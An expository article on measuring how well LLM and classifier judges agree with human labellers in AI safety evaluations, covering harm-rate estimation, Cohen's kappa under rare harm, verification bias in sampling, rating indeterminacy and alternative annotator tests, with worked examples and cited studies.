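# Measuring agreement between human and model judges in safety evaluations

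## What a judge model is and why its agreement with people is measured

In AI evaluation, a judge is a language model or a trained classifier that labels another model's answers. Safety evaluations mostly use two labels, harmful and harmless, and the main result is the share of answers that the judge labels harmful. Evaluators use judges because people cannot read every answer, and they justify this by showing that the judge agrees with people on a smaller set. Researchers have argued about how to measure such agreement since the 1880s, first in weather forecasting and later in survey research and linguistics. Measuring it is difficult when one label is rare, as the harmful label usually is in safety evaluations.

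### How a safety evaluation produces a harm rate

An evaluation starts from a set of prompts, often written to draw out harmful behaviour. The tested model answers each prompt, and the judge reads each answer, with or without the prompt, and outputs a verdict. The evaluation aims to estimate the harm rate, which is the share of the tested model's answers that are harmful. The raw estimate is the share of answers that the judge flags. When the prompts are attacks on the model's safety training, researchers call this estimate the attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. To judge answers, 39 of the 76 papers used a trained classifier, 35 used a language model with a judging prompt and 13 used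 human labellers, often in combination.

Some judges output a score, so the evaluator also has to pick a cutoff. Wan and colleagues used a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5. From the same scores on the same answers, they got a harm rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

People label only a sample, because if they labelled everything there would be no need for a judge. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, two judges both returned usable verdicts on 20,548 answers, while three people labelled about 1,000. The majority view of those three people served as the reference label, which is the human label (or settled result of several) that an evaluator compares the judge against. The answers that have both a judge verdict and a reference label make up the validation sample. All of the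 evaluator's evidence about the judge's quality comes from this sample, and the evaluator has to generalize from it to the thousands of answers that nobody read. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) states that reporting judge scores without any measure of their alignment with people is never correct, unless the judges are themselves the object of study.

### Why 96% agreement can mean very little

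Take an invented validation sample of 1,000 answers, a random draw from a larger evaluation.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reference label: harmless | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of answers that are harmful according to the reference labels, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The judge flags 70 answers, or 7%. Observed agreement, the share of answers that two raters label the same way, is (40 + 920) / 1,000, or 96%.

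One line of code that passes every answer would match the reference label on all 950 harmless answers and miss all 50 harmful ones, giving an observed agreement of 95%. The judge's agreement is only one percentage point higher. It catches 40 of the harmful answers but also flags 30 harmless ones, so it matches the reference label on 10 more answers than the code does.

A real judge can agree with people less often than one that passes every answer. Wan and colleagues labelled 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave under attack, and found 48 harmful. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 harmless answers, so it agreed with the labels on 92.3% of answers. Passing every answer would have given 95.4% agreement. Much of the agreement in these data also came from easy answers. All eight automated evaluators in the study (seven judges and a simple search for refusal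 phrases) passed the same 918 answers and flagged the same 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful answers, so most of the answers that decide the harm rate were in dispute.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, had the same problem with a judge that checks whether citations are real. The judge matched hand-checked labels on 96% of 50 citations, well above Naboulsi's preset threshold of 90%. But 88% of those citations were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%, and the difference was not statistically significant on so small a sample (p = 0.125). Naboulsi then labelled 150 more citations, deliberately over-representing fabricated ones. On these, the judge scored 71.9% against 54.6% for the constant answer, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. The two samples are not comparable, but the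 second provides much stronger evidence that the judge works, despite the lower score.

Norman (2026) and two co-authors, who evaluated 21 judges from nine providers, report that plain observed agreement is still the usual check. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, they found that Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than observed agreement.

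### Three questions behind one number

Evaluators often use a single agreement figure to support three claims: that the judge could replace a human rater, that its verdicts are correct, and that the harm rate it yields is trustworthy. One of these claims can be true when another is false, so each needs its own statistics.

Agreement coefficients such as Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 measure consistency, which is what matters when asking whether raters are interchangeable. Neither rater counts as the truth, and swapping the two doesn't change the result. The natural comparison for a judge's agreement with people is how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable model behaviour, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and six annotators, and 0.76 between pairs of annotators who had labelled the same answers. That is decent evidence that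 the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with one another, though it rests on only 90 answers. It doesn't show that the labels were right, because two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*.

Correctness is asymmetric because the evaluator treats the reference label as the truth and counts the judge's departures from it as errors. The evaluator measures these errors separately for each class. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels correctly, 40 of 50 or 80% in the table, and specificity is the same share for harmless answers, 920 of 950 or about 96.8%. The pass-everything judge has a sensitivity of zero, so its failure is visible here. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that agreement coefficients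 measure the wrong quantity for choosing a judge, because correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known.

That argument holds when the truth is known, but the truth about harmfulness is seldom known as it is for, say, a blood test. For example, one of the Llama models answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues attribute some such splits to different criteria for harm, and they describe their own labels, which came from a single annotator, as one explicit reference rather than ground truth. James (2026) likewise argues in *Counting on Consensus* that human labels can no longer serve as an unquestioned gold standard. A judgment is therefore correct only by a stated criterion, and a judge with low sensitivity may be applying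 a different one.

Observed agreement falls as the total number of missed harmful answers and wrongly flagged harmless ones rises. The error in the raw harm rate depends on the difference between the two counts. In the table, the judge wrongly flags 30 answers and misses 10, so it counts 20 too many as harmful, and the raw harm rate is 7% instead of 5%. A judge that missed 30 and wrongly flagged 10 would also agree with people on 96% of answers, but its raw harm rate would be 3%.

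A judge's errors can also cancel out, so that its overall rate is close to the human one. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 of the 1,040 Llama answers, while people labelled 48 as harmful. Its overall rate of 5.6% was therefore only a point too high, even though it caught just 13 of the 48. The errors did not cancel out when Wan and colleagues compared the two models. By the human labels, 4.2% of Llama-2's answers and 5.0% of Llama-3's were harmful. The classifier's rates were further apart, at 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama-3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons.

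*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a paper on a training method, shows why the direction of a judge's errors matters even when agreement is high. All its harm rates come from one judge, GPT-4o-mini. People labelled 100 answers that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed, and they agreed with it on 93% of the 200. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had passed a harmful answer. The paper concludes that its harm rates are mild under-estimates, but the under-estimation may be more than mild. If a judge passed 93% of all answers, as in the invented table, and 13% of those were harmful, it would miss about 12 harmful answers in every 100 while flagging only 7.

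Useful estimates of the harm rate therefore correct the judge's raw figure using the validation sample and include a margin of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes one way to do this, by combining many judge verdicts with a random sample of human labels.

*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models anticipate what users need, claims only that its judge is good enough for comparing overall pass rates, and explicitly not that the judge is interchangeable with human raters. A moderate kappa doesn't establish even this more modest claim, because comparing models requires the judge's errors to affect each model about equally. The benchmark's human-labelled sample was too small to measure agreement for each model.

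### Correcting for chance

A well-known early example of a pass-everything judge is a forecaster who always predicts "no tornado". In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. Murphy (1996) recounts the response in *The Finley Affair*. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times, and 28 of those forecasts were correct; 51 tornadoes occurred in all. Gilbert calculated how many hits a random forecaster would expect from the same number of tornado forecasts (about 1.8) and gave credit only for hits above that number, which produced a score of 0.216.

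Later that year, the logician C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had raised a false alarm from the share of tornadoes he had forecast, which gives 0.523. This measure equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and statisticians now call it Youden's J. In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle extended Gilbert's subtraction to the correct "no tornado" forecasts and got 0.355. Forecasters call Doolittle's measure the Heidke skill score, and it is algebraically the same as Cohen's kappa, which appeared 72 years later. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian guide to forecast verification, rounds the score to 36%. Doolittle himself wrote that taking chance out of percentages that mix two unlike kinds of forecast "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

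The coefficients that evaluators use today descend from work in the social sciences. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published one named S in 1954, Scott published pi in 1955 and Cohen published kappa in 1960. Computational linguists took up this family in the 1990s to check the people who label their texts. Artstein and Poesio show that S, pi and kappa all share one form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

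Chance agreement is the agreement expected without any shared judgement, under the coefficient's assumptions. The coefficient is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by the largest value that difference could take. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreements.

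S, pi and kappa use the same observed agreement and differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. S treats all labels as equally likely, so with two labels chance agreement is 0.5. The judge in the table then scores (0.96 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.92, and the pass-everything judge scores 0.90, so the correction barely separates them. Adding a third label that no rater uses raises the table judge's score to 0.94 for the same verdicts. Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa instead estimate chance from the labels the raters gave, with pi pooling the raters and kappa keeping each rater's own rates. When one label dominates, both estimates of chance agreement are very high. Two raters who both label 95% of items one way, at random, will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. If chance agreement were 0.90, the table's 96% would give a coefficient of only 0.60.

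On safety data, raw agreement can be far higher than chance-corrected agreement. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether judges give the same verdict on an answer and its translations. On answers to requests such as financial advice, the safety verdicts of one judge, Command-A, matched across six languages 98.67% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09. The paper allows that the high raw figure may merely reflect how common one label is, or that the skew may have lowered alpha even though the verdicts nearly always match. Which explanation is right depends on whether the way alpha estimates chance agreement suits the data.

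## Collecting human labels to compare with the judge

Every agreement statistic depends on which answers people labelled and under what conditions. An evaluator has to decide which answers to sample, how many people label each one, whether they see the judge's verdict, and how to resolve their disagreements.

### Random sampling and sampling by verdict

The simplest design is a random sample. A share measured in the sample directly estimates the same share in the whole evaluation, but when harm is rare, people have to read many answers to find a few harmful ones. At a prevalence of 5%, they read 20 answers on average for each harmful one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on how to allocate a budget of human labels, shows that estimating a share θ with a standard error of τ takes θ(1 − θ)/τ² random labels. For a harm rate of 5% and a standard error of one percentage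 point, that is 475 labels, about 24 of them on harmful answers.

The main alternative is to sample by the judge's verdict. Suppose that nobody has yet labelled the 1,000 answers in the running example. The judge has flagged 70 and passed 930, and people now label all 70 flagged answers and a random tenth of the passed ones. On average, they will find this:

| | Judge flags (all labelled) | Judge passes (a tenth labelled) |
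|---|---|---|
| Reference label: harmful | 40 | 1 |
| Reference label: harmless | 30 | 92 |
| Total | 70 | 93 |

If the evaluator pools these 163 answers without weighting them, the judge appears to catch 40 of 41 harmful ones, a sensitivity of 0.98 instead of 0.80, because the sample contains every harmful answer the judge caught but only a tenth of those it missed. The evaluator corrects this by weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a flagged answer counts once and a passed answer counts ten times. The one missed answer then counts as 10 and the 92 harmless answers that passed count as 920, which restores the original table.

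| | Pooled without weights | Weighted by group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40/41 = 0.98 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | 92/122 = 0.75 | 920/950 = 0.97 |
| Observed agreement | 132/163 = 81% | 960/1,000 = 96% |
| Prevalence | 41/163 = 25% | 50/1,000 = 5% |

Agreement coefficients need the same weights, because they come from the same four cells.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, attribute it to doctors checking only selected patients against the gold standard. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40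 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%.

The usual correction, from Begg and Greenes, applies the proportions found among verified patients to the unverified ones, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. In the scan example, two thirds of all abnormal scans and an eighth of all normal ones would then count as cancer. Sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%, whereas the uncorrected figures wrongly showed sensitivity as the higher of the two.

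The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result and the same recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to verify does not depend on who has the disease, as *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains. A script that draws answers at random within each verdict group satisfies this assumption. An evaluator who hand-picks interesting answers, or drops those that labellers found confusing, probably violates it.

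Weighting also adds no information about misses. In the running example, the sampled tenth of passed answers will contain no harmful answers about a third of the time, and the weighted sensitivity will then be 100%. If the sample contains two, the weighted sensitivity will be 67%. The simulation study's full title describes corrections as inadequate "when there are few false negatives", which is normal in safety evaluations.

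For comparison, 163 answers drawn at random would include about 11 that the judge flagged and about 8 that were harmful, of which the judge would have missed one or two. Sampling by verdict gives a much better estimate of how many flags are correct, because it yields 70 flagged answers instead of 11, but it finds no more of the misses. An evaluator who cares mainly about sensitivity should label more passed answers, preferably suspicious ones. In the Llama data of Wan and colleagues, 39 of the 48 harmful answers were among the 112 on which automated evaluators disagreed. Labelling all 112 and a random share of the rest, with a weight for each group, would have found most of the harmful answers with far less reading.

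*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) compared using one sampling rate for all ratings with using a separate rate for each group of ratings. Separate rates reduced the number of human labels by at most 12.9%, when the judge predicted human ratings very well in one group and poorly in the other.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the labels by true class instead. The evaluator starts with a pilot that has equal numbers from both classes, uses it to estimate the judge's error rates, and then splits the remaining labels between the classes to shorten the confidence interval. But as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* notes, nobody knows an answer's true class until a person has read it. Collecting 50 harmful answers from the running example would mean reading all 1,000. Taking them from the flagged answers would require less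 reading but would reintroduce verification bias.

Samples can also be balanced across the tested models. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a science benchmark, experts checked 15 items from each of nine models for each score, spread over the judge's output levels. The paper notes that its statistics describe this validation sample, not average agreement over the benchmark's raw output. Weighting the items would give that average. Equal numbers per model also help show whether the judge treats models alike, although 15 items can reveal only very large differences.

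### Labelling only the answers that a judge has flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of safety judges with 6,642 human labels (one passage gives 6,442, but the paper's two batches add up to 6,642). The researchers randomly sampled 100 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and collected answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. A first judge, a language model fine-tuned to grade answers for the StrongREJECT benchmark, scored every answer from 0 to 1. People labelled only the answers that scored above 0.5. The researchers reasoned that most other answers were refusals or irrelevant, so labelling them would use up the budget and reveal few disagreements.

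Labellers saw the original request and the model's answer, and rated the answer from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 and above counted as harmful. Labellers judged the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and obtained 4,272 through Labelbox, a labelling service, whose workers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. A review of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether an answer was harmful.

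People rated 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) as harmful and 5,205 (78%) as harmless. The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also notes that the counts fall as the ratings rise from 1 to 5, which confirms that most answers were harmless. Nearly four in five of the first judge's flags were therefore false alarms, although the paper calls the split relatively balanced. Even a judge that seldom errs can produce this many false alarms when an evaluation draws thousands of answers per request.

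The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so that guessing would score 50%. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. HarmBench's classifier scored 45% on one tested model's answers to unmodified requests and 58% on another's.

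A different cutoff would not have made the judges accurate. The researchers computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, on answers from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. The judges could also be wrong when they agreed with each other. For several of the 100 requests, they were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels, which suggests that their errors are correlated.

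These poor results are partly due to how the researchers selected the answers. If people labelled only the 70 flagged answers in the running example, the judge would be right on 40 of them, or 57%. If the evaluator then balanced the set to 30 harmful and 30 harmless answers, the judge would score exactly 50%, even though it agrees with people on 96% of all answers. Any second judge with the same verdicts would also score 50%. The four judges in the study differ from the StrongREJECT judge, but to the extent that they make the same mistakes, the selection pushes their scores towards chance. The paper concludes that judges are barely better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations, but its data support this only for answers that another judge has already flagged.

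That is still a problem for anyone who hopes to use a second judge to check the first one's flags. It also affects reported results, because the raw harm rate is calculated from the flagged answers. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct), the attack that had looked strongest in one comparison turned out to be the weakest.

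However, this correction can only lower a harm rate, because it removes false alarms without adding harmful answers that the first judge missed. The answers that judge passed had no chance of being selected for checking, so its sensitivity remains unknown and weighting cannot help. A few hundred labels on randomly chosen passed answers would have given at least a rough limit on the misses.

The researchers also released two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, on which average accuracy was 70%. It should give more reliable harm rates, but only for the kinds of harm that judges recognise easily. JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers that at most one judge got right.

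### How many people label each answer, and what they see

Labelling mistakes distort a judge's measured sensitivity more when harmful answers are rare. Suppose one person labels all 1,000 answers in the running example, recognises all 50 harmful ones, and wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. That adds 19 false labels, so more than a quarter of the 69 "harmful" reference labels are wrong. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, the judge will have correctly marked nearly all of those 19 answers as harmless. Each of these counts as a miss, so its measured sensitivity is 0.59 even though its true sensitivity is 0.80.

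Taking the majority vote of three labellers reduces the expected number of false labels from 19 to about one, assuming they make mistakes independently. If two labellers misread the guidelines in the same way, they will outvote the one who read them correctly, so the guidelines need to be clear even with extra labellers.

Collecting three labels for every answer may cost too much. A cheaper plan is to collect one label for each answer, then two more for every answer marked harmful and for a random sample of the others. Without the random sample, the extra labels could remove answers from the harmful count but never add any.

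Labellers should not see the judge's verdict. A person who knows it may defer to it on difficult answers, which would inflate agreement where the comparison is most informative. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the expert labellers worked from sheets that omitted the judge's label and the tested model's name. The evaluator should also shuffle flagged and passed answers together, since a labeller who receives only flagged answers can easily guess the verdict.

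### Disputes and answers with two defensible labels

Labellers who disagree can vote, discuss the answer until they settle on a label, or hand it to an expert. Whichever method the evaluator chooses, the original labels are worth keeping, because agreement between people is informative only if they labelled independently. Labels changed after a discussion make the labellers look more consistent than they were.

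These methods can settle disputes caused by carelessness or a misread guideline, but sometimes the criterion itself allows more than one answer. For example, a model might refuse a request and then write a short story that contains part of what the user wanted. A reasonable person could call that response harmful or harmless. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most labelling tasks force raters to pick one label, so the evaluator never learns that they would have accepted the other.

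Forcing people to label every answer harmful or harmless can make the worse judge score higher. Suppose 20 of 100 answers could defensibly be labeled either way, and people who have to choose call all 20 harmless. Judge A calls those 20 harmful and labels the other 80 correctly. Judge B calls the 20 harmless but gets 10 of the 80 clear answers wrong. A then agrees with people on 80% of answers and B on 90%, so the evaluator picks B, even though all of A's verdicts are defensible and 10 of B's are not.

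With "response set" labelling, people mark every label they consider reasonable. On the 20 ambiguous answers, they would tick both "harmful" and "harmless", so A would have no errors and B would have 10. The evaluator can then compare the probability that people include each label with the probability that the judge does, for example using the mean squared difference.

Guerdan and colleagues tested both approaches on 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial models as judges. Judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, selecting a judge by a forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts. Models also differed greatly in how they handled ambiguity. On the fluency task, after rejecting the positive label in a forced choice, they would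 still have included it in a response set 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

The 31% is a worst case, and it is partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only forced-choice labels from people. The researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second label, and they tried a range of values taken from the models. Simple agreement measures chose judges poorly even when that rate was low. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole distribution of labels, continued to choose well until the rate reached about 20% to 30%. The tasks included toxicity but were mostly about text quality, so it isn't clear how much of this would apply to harmfulness.

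The easiest remedy is to write a rule for the ambiguous cases or add a defined "maybe" option. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, has a rule that unworkable instructions can still count as harmful. If no rule works, an evaluator who already has forced-choice labels can collect both kinds of label for a small subset and estimate how one translates into the other. In the experiments, about 100 answers with both kinds of label worked almost as well as complete information.

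### Human agreement as a baseline

Disagreement among people generally limits how often a judge can agree with them. If people agree with one another on only 85% of answers, 85% may be a good result for the judge. But both kinds of agreement must be measured the same way, and a common mistake is to compare the judge with the majority label while comparing people with each other. Suppose that three people and a judge each label 90% of answers correctly, with independent mistakes. Two of the people will agree on 82% of answers. The majority of the three will be right on about 97%, so the judge will agree with the majority on 88%. The judge then seems six points better than a human labeller, even though they are equally accurate.

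*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced the alternative annotator test, which avoids this by leaving out one person at a time. It needs at least three labellers. For each answer, the evaluator removes one person's label, then computes what share of the remaining people agree with the judge and what share agree with the removed person. The judge does at least as well as that person if its share is equal or higher. Averaging these results over all answers gives the probability that the judge matches or beats that person, and the reverse comparison gives the probability that the person matches or beats the judge.

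The judge wins against a person if its probability is significantly higher than the person's probability minus a margin ε. The margin reflects the lower cost of model labels. Its recommended value is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The evaluator repeats the test for every person, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the judge if it wins against at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues suggest labelling 50 to 100 items, but with a margin of 0.1 their judges typically needed 100 to 150. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one type of prompt.

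This test can go badly wrong when harm is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are harmful and three people agree on all 100 labels. A judge that passes everything ties with each person on 95 answers and loses on 5. Its deficit of 5 percentage points is significantly smaller than even the strictest margin (p ≈ 0.012), so the judge wins against all three people despite catching none of the harmful answers. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for imbalanced labels, and safety evaluators should not use the test without it.

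*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor for datasets in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel with alpha for the mixed panel. The judge passes if the evaluator can be 95% confident that the mixed panel's disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, is less than 10% higher than the human panel's. Because alpha corrects for chance, the pass-everything judge fails this test. In the example above, that judge would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48, and no drop is allowed because the human panel's disagreement is zero and 10% of zero is zero.

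In simulations with 100 items, the new test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. Tasks with only two labels need more items. There is also some evidence from real data. On a set of photographs with known correct labels, the test accepted 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

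Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35%) with a standard prompt. This rose to 95 (47%) when each judge used its best prompt, though some of the increase may be luck because each judge had several attempts. One dataset, DICES-350, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Alpha among its human raters was only 0.20. Replacing one person with a judge lowered alpha to between 0.06 and 0.16 for ten of the eleven models and raised it to 0.22 for the other, Gemma-3-12B.

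When people disagree a lot, the original test becomes harder to pass because the remaining labellers are too inconsistent to show who matches them better, while the successor becomes easier because its margin grows with human disagreement. Omar and colleagues found that even a judge that labels at random starts to pass the successor when people's alpha is below 0.1. They recommend using it only when alpha is at least 0.2, a threshold that DICES-350 barely meets.

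A judge that passes either test can replace one labeller among several, but most safety evaluations require more than that. Two people on a panel of three can outvote the judge when it is wrong, whereas the judge labels thousands of answers alone in the evaluation itself, so any mistake it makes consistently will directly distort the harm rate.

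## Cohen's kappa and why it falls when harmful items are rare

Cohen's kappa compares a judge's agreement with the reference labels to the agreement expected if the judge flagged the same number of answers at random. It depends on both the judge's accuracy and how common harmful answers are in the sample. When harm is rare, a small change in prevalence can change kappa more than a large improvement in the judge.

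### Calculating kappa for the running example

People labelled 5% of the 1,000 answers as harmful, and the judge flagged 7%. If the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with the labels, it would flag 7% of the harmful answers and 7% of the harmless ones. The two would then both choose "harmful" on 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.0035 of the answers, and both choose "harmless" on 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.8835. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.887, and almost all of it comes from harmless answers. Kappa is therefore

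κ = (0.96 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.073 / 0.113 = 0.65.

The judge and the people agree on 960 answers, 73 more than the 887 expected by chance. Perfect agreement would be 113 more than chance, so the judge achieves 65% of the possible improvement.

A second way of writing kappa separates the judge's accuracy from the prevalence. Let p be the prevalence and q the share of answers that the judge flags. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is 0.768 here. It is also the difference between the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (80%) and the share of harmless ones (3.2%). The flag rate q is a weighted average of those two shares, so the judge flags harmful answers more often than average by (1 − p)J, or 0.73. Multiplying by p gives the share of answers that both call harmful in excess of chance, p(1 − p)J = 0.0365. The excess for "harmless" is always the same size,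 because the row and column totals are fixed. Observed agreement therefore exceeds chance agreement by 2p(1 − p)J. The denominator of kappa, one minus chance agreement, is the probability that two unrelated raters disagree, so

κ = 2p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

When half the answers are harmful, the denominator is always 0.5 and kappa equals J. At any other prevalence, kappa also depends on p and q.

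### What happens as harmful answers become rarer

Suppose that the judge keeps its sensitivity of 0.80 and its specificity of 0.968 while the prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | Judge flags | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.6% | 88.4% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 96% |
| 20% | 18.5% | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.79 | 86% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 96.0% | 0.89 | 0.65 | 57% |
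| 2% | 4.7% | 96.5% | 0.93 | 0.46 | 34% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 96.7% | 0.95 | 0.31 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 | 2% |

Observed agreement rises steadily down the table while kappa falls from 0.77 to 0.05, even though the judge is the same throughout. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 1,000 answers contains 10 harmful ones. The judge correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags about 31 of the 990 harmless answers, so about four in five flags are wrong. To keep its kappa of 0.65 at 1% prevalence with the same sensitivity, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.3%.

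Medical statisticians have known for decades that kappa depends strongly on true prevalence. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* discusses this dependence in epidemiology. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) illustrates it with a chest sign for which four physicians had a kappa of 0.50. A sensitivity of 0.92, a specificity of 0.93 and a prevalence of 10% would produce that value. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 1%, kappa would be 0.10.

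The physicians' kappa falls faster than the one in the table because it compares physicians with each other, and both raters make mistakes. When two raters are equally accurate and err independently, the numerator contains J squared instead of J. At a prevalence of 5%, two judges as accurate as the one in the running example would have a kappa of 0.43 with each other, although each has 0.65 with the reference labels. A single labeller's mistakes lower a judge's kappa in the same way.

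When harmful answers are rare, kappa also depends very little on how many of them the judge misses. Erdmann and colleagues consider a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 and a prevalence of 1%, for which kappa is 0.14. Near that point, one more percentage point of prevalence adds about 0.12 to kappa, one more point of specificity adds 0.026, and one more point of sensitivity adds 0.003. If the judge in the running example stopped missing harmful answers, its kappa at a prevalence of 1% would rise from 0.31 to 0.38. If it instead kept missing a fifth of them but halved its false alarms, its kappa would rise to 0.47, so an evaluator choosing by kappa would prefer this second change.

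### Comparisons that kappa does not support

A higher kappa on one benchmark than on another doesn't show that the judge is more accurate on the first. The judge in the running example has a J of 0.77 and a kappa of 0.65, but a less accurate judge, with a J of 0.70, would have a kappa of 0.70 on a benchmark where half the answers are harmful. Comparisons between harm categories have the same problem. If people call 20% of answers about fraud harmful but only 1% of answers about weapons, the judge's kappa will be 0.79 for fraud and 0.31 for weapons even if it is equally accurate on both.

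The rarity of harmful items also affects comparisons over time. If better safety training lowers a model's harm rate from 5% to 1%, an evaluator who validates the same judge on the new model's answers will find that kappa has halved, and may wrongly conclude that the judge works poorly on the new model. For the same reason, it is harder for a judge to reach a fixed pass mark such as 0.6, or a verbal band such as "moderate" or "substantial", when the model being tested is safer.

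These examples assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. A safer model's few harmful answers may be subtler, and the judge may miss a larger share of them. Either this or lower prevalence can reduce kappa, so the evaluator has to check sensitivity and specificity directly to tell which has changed.

Kappa also depends on how people choose the validation sample. Erdmann and colleagues insist on a random sample from the population of interest, and they criticise several papers that recommend balancing the classes. For the running example, a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers would give a kappa of 0.77, but the evaluator will never meet a population with that balance. Enriching the sample with harmful answers doesn't always raise kappa, though. In the earlier design, where people labelled every flagged answer and a tenth of the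 rest, the unweighted counts give a kappa of 0.59 because they overstate the judge's sensitivity but greatly understate its specificity. Weighting the answers restores kappa to 0.65.

Pooling criteria can make kappa misleadingly high. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, describe a rubric with two criteria. The judge's kappa is 0.9 on the one that applies to 80% of items and 0.2 on the one that applies to 5%. The average is 0.55, but they put the kappa for all decisions pooled at about 0.85.

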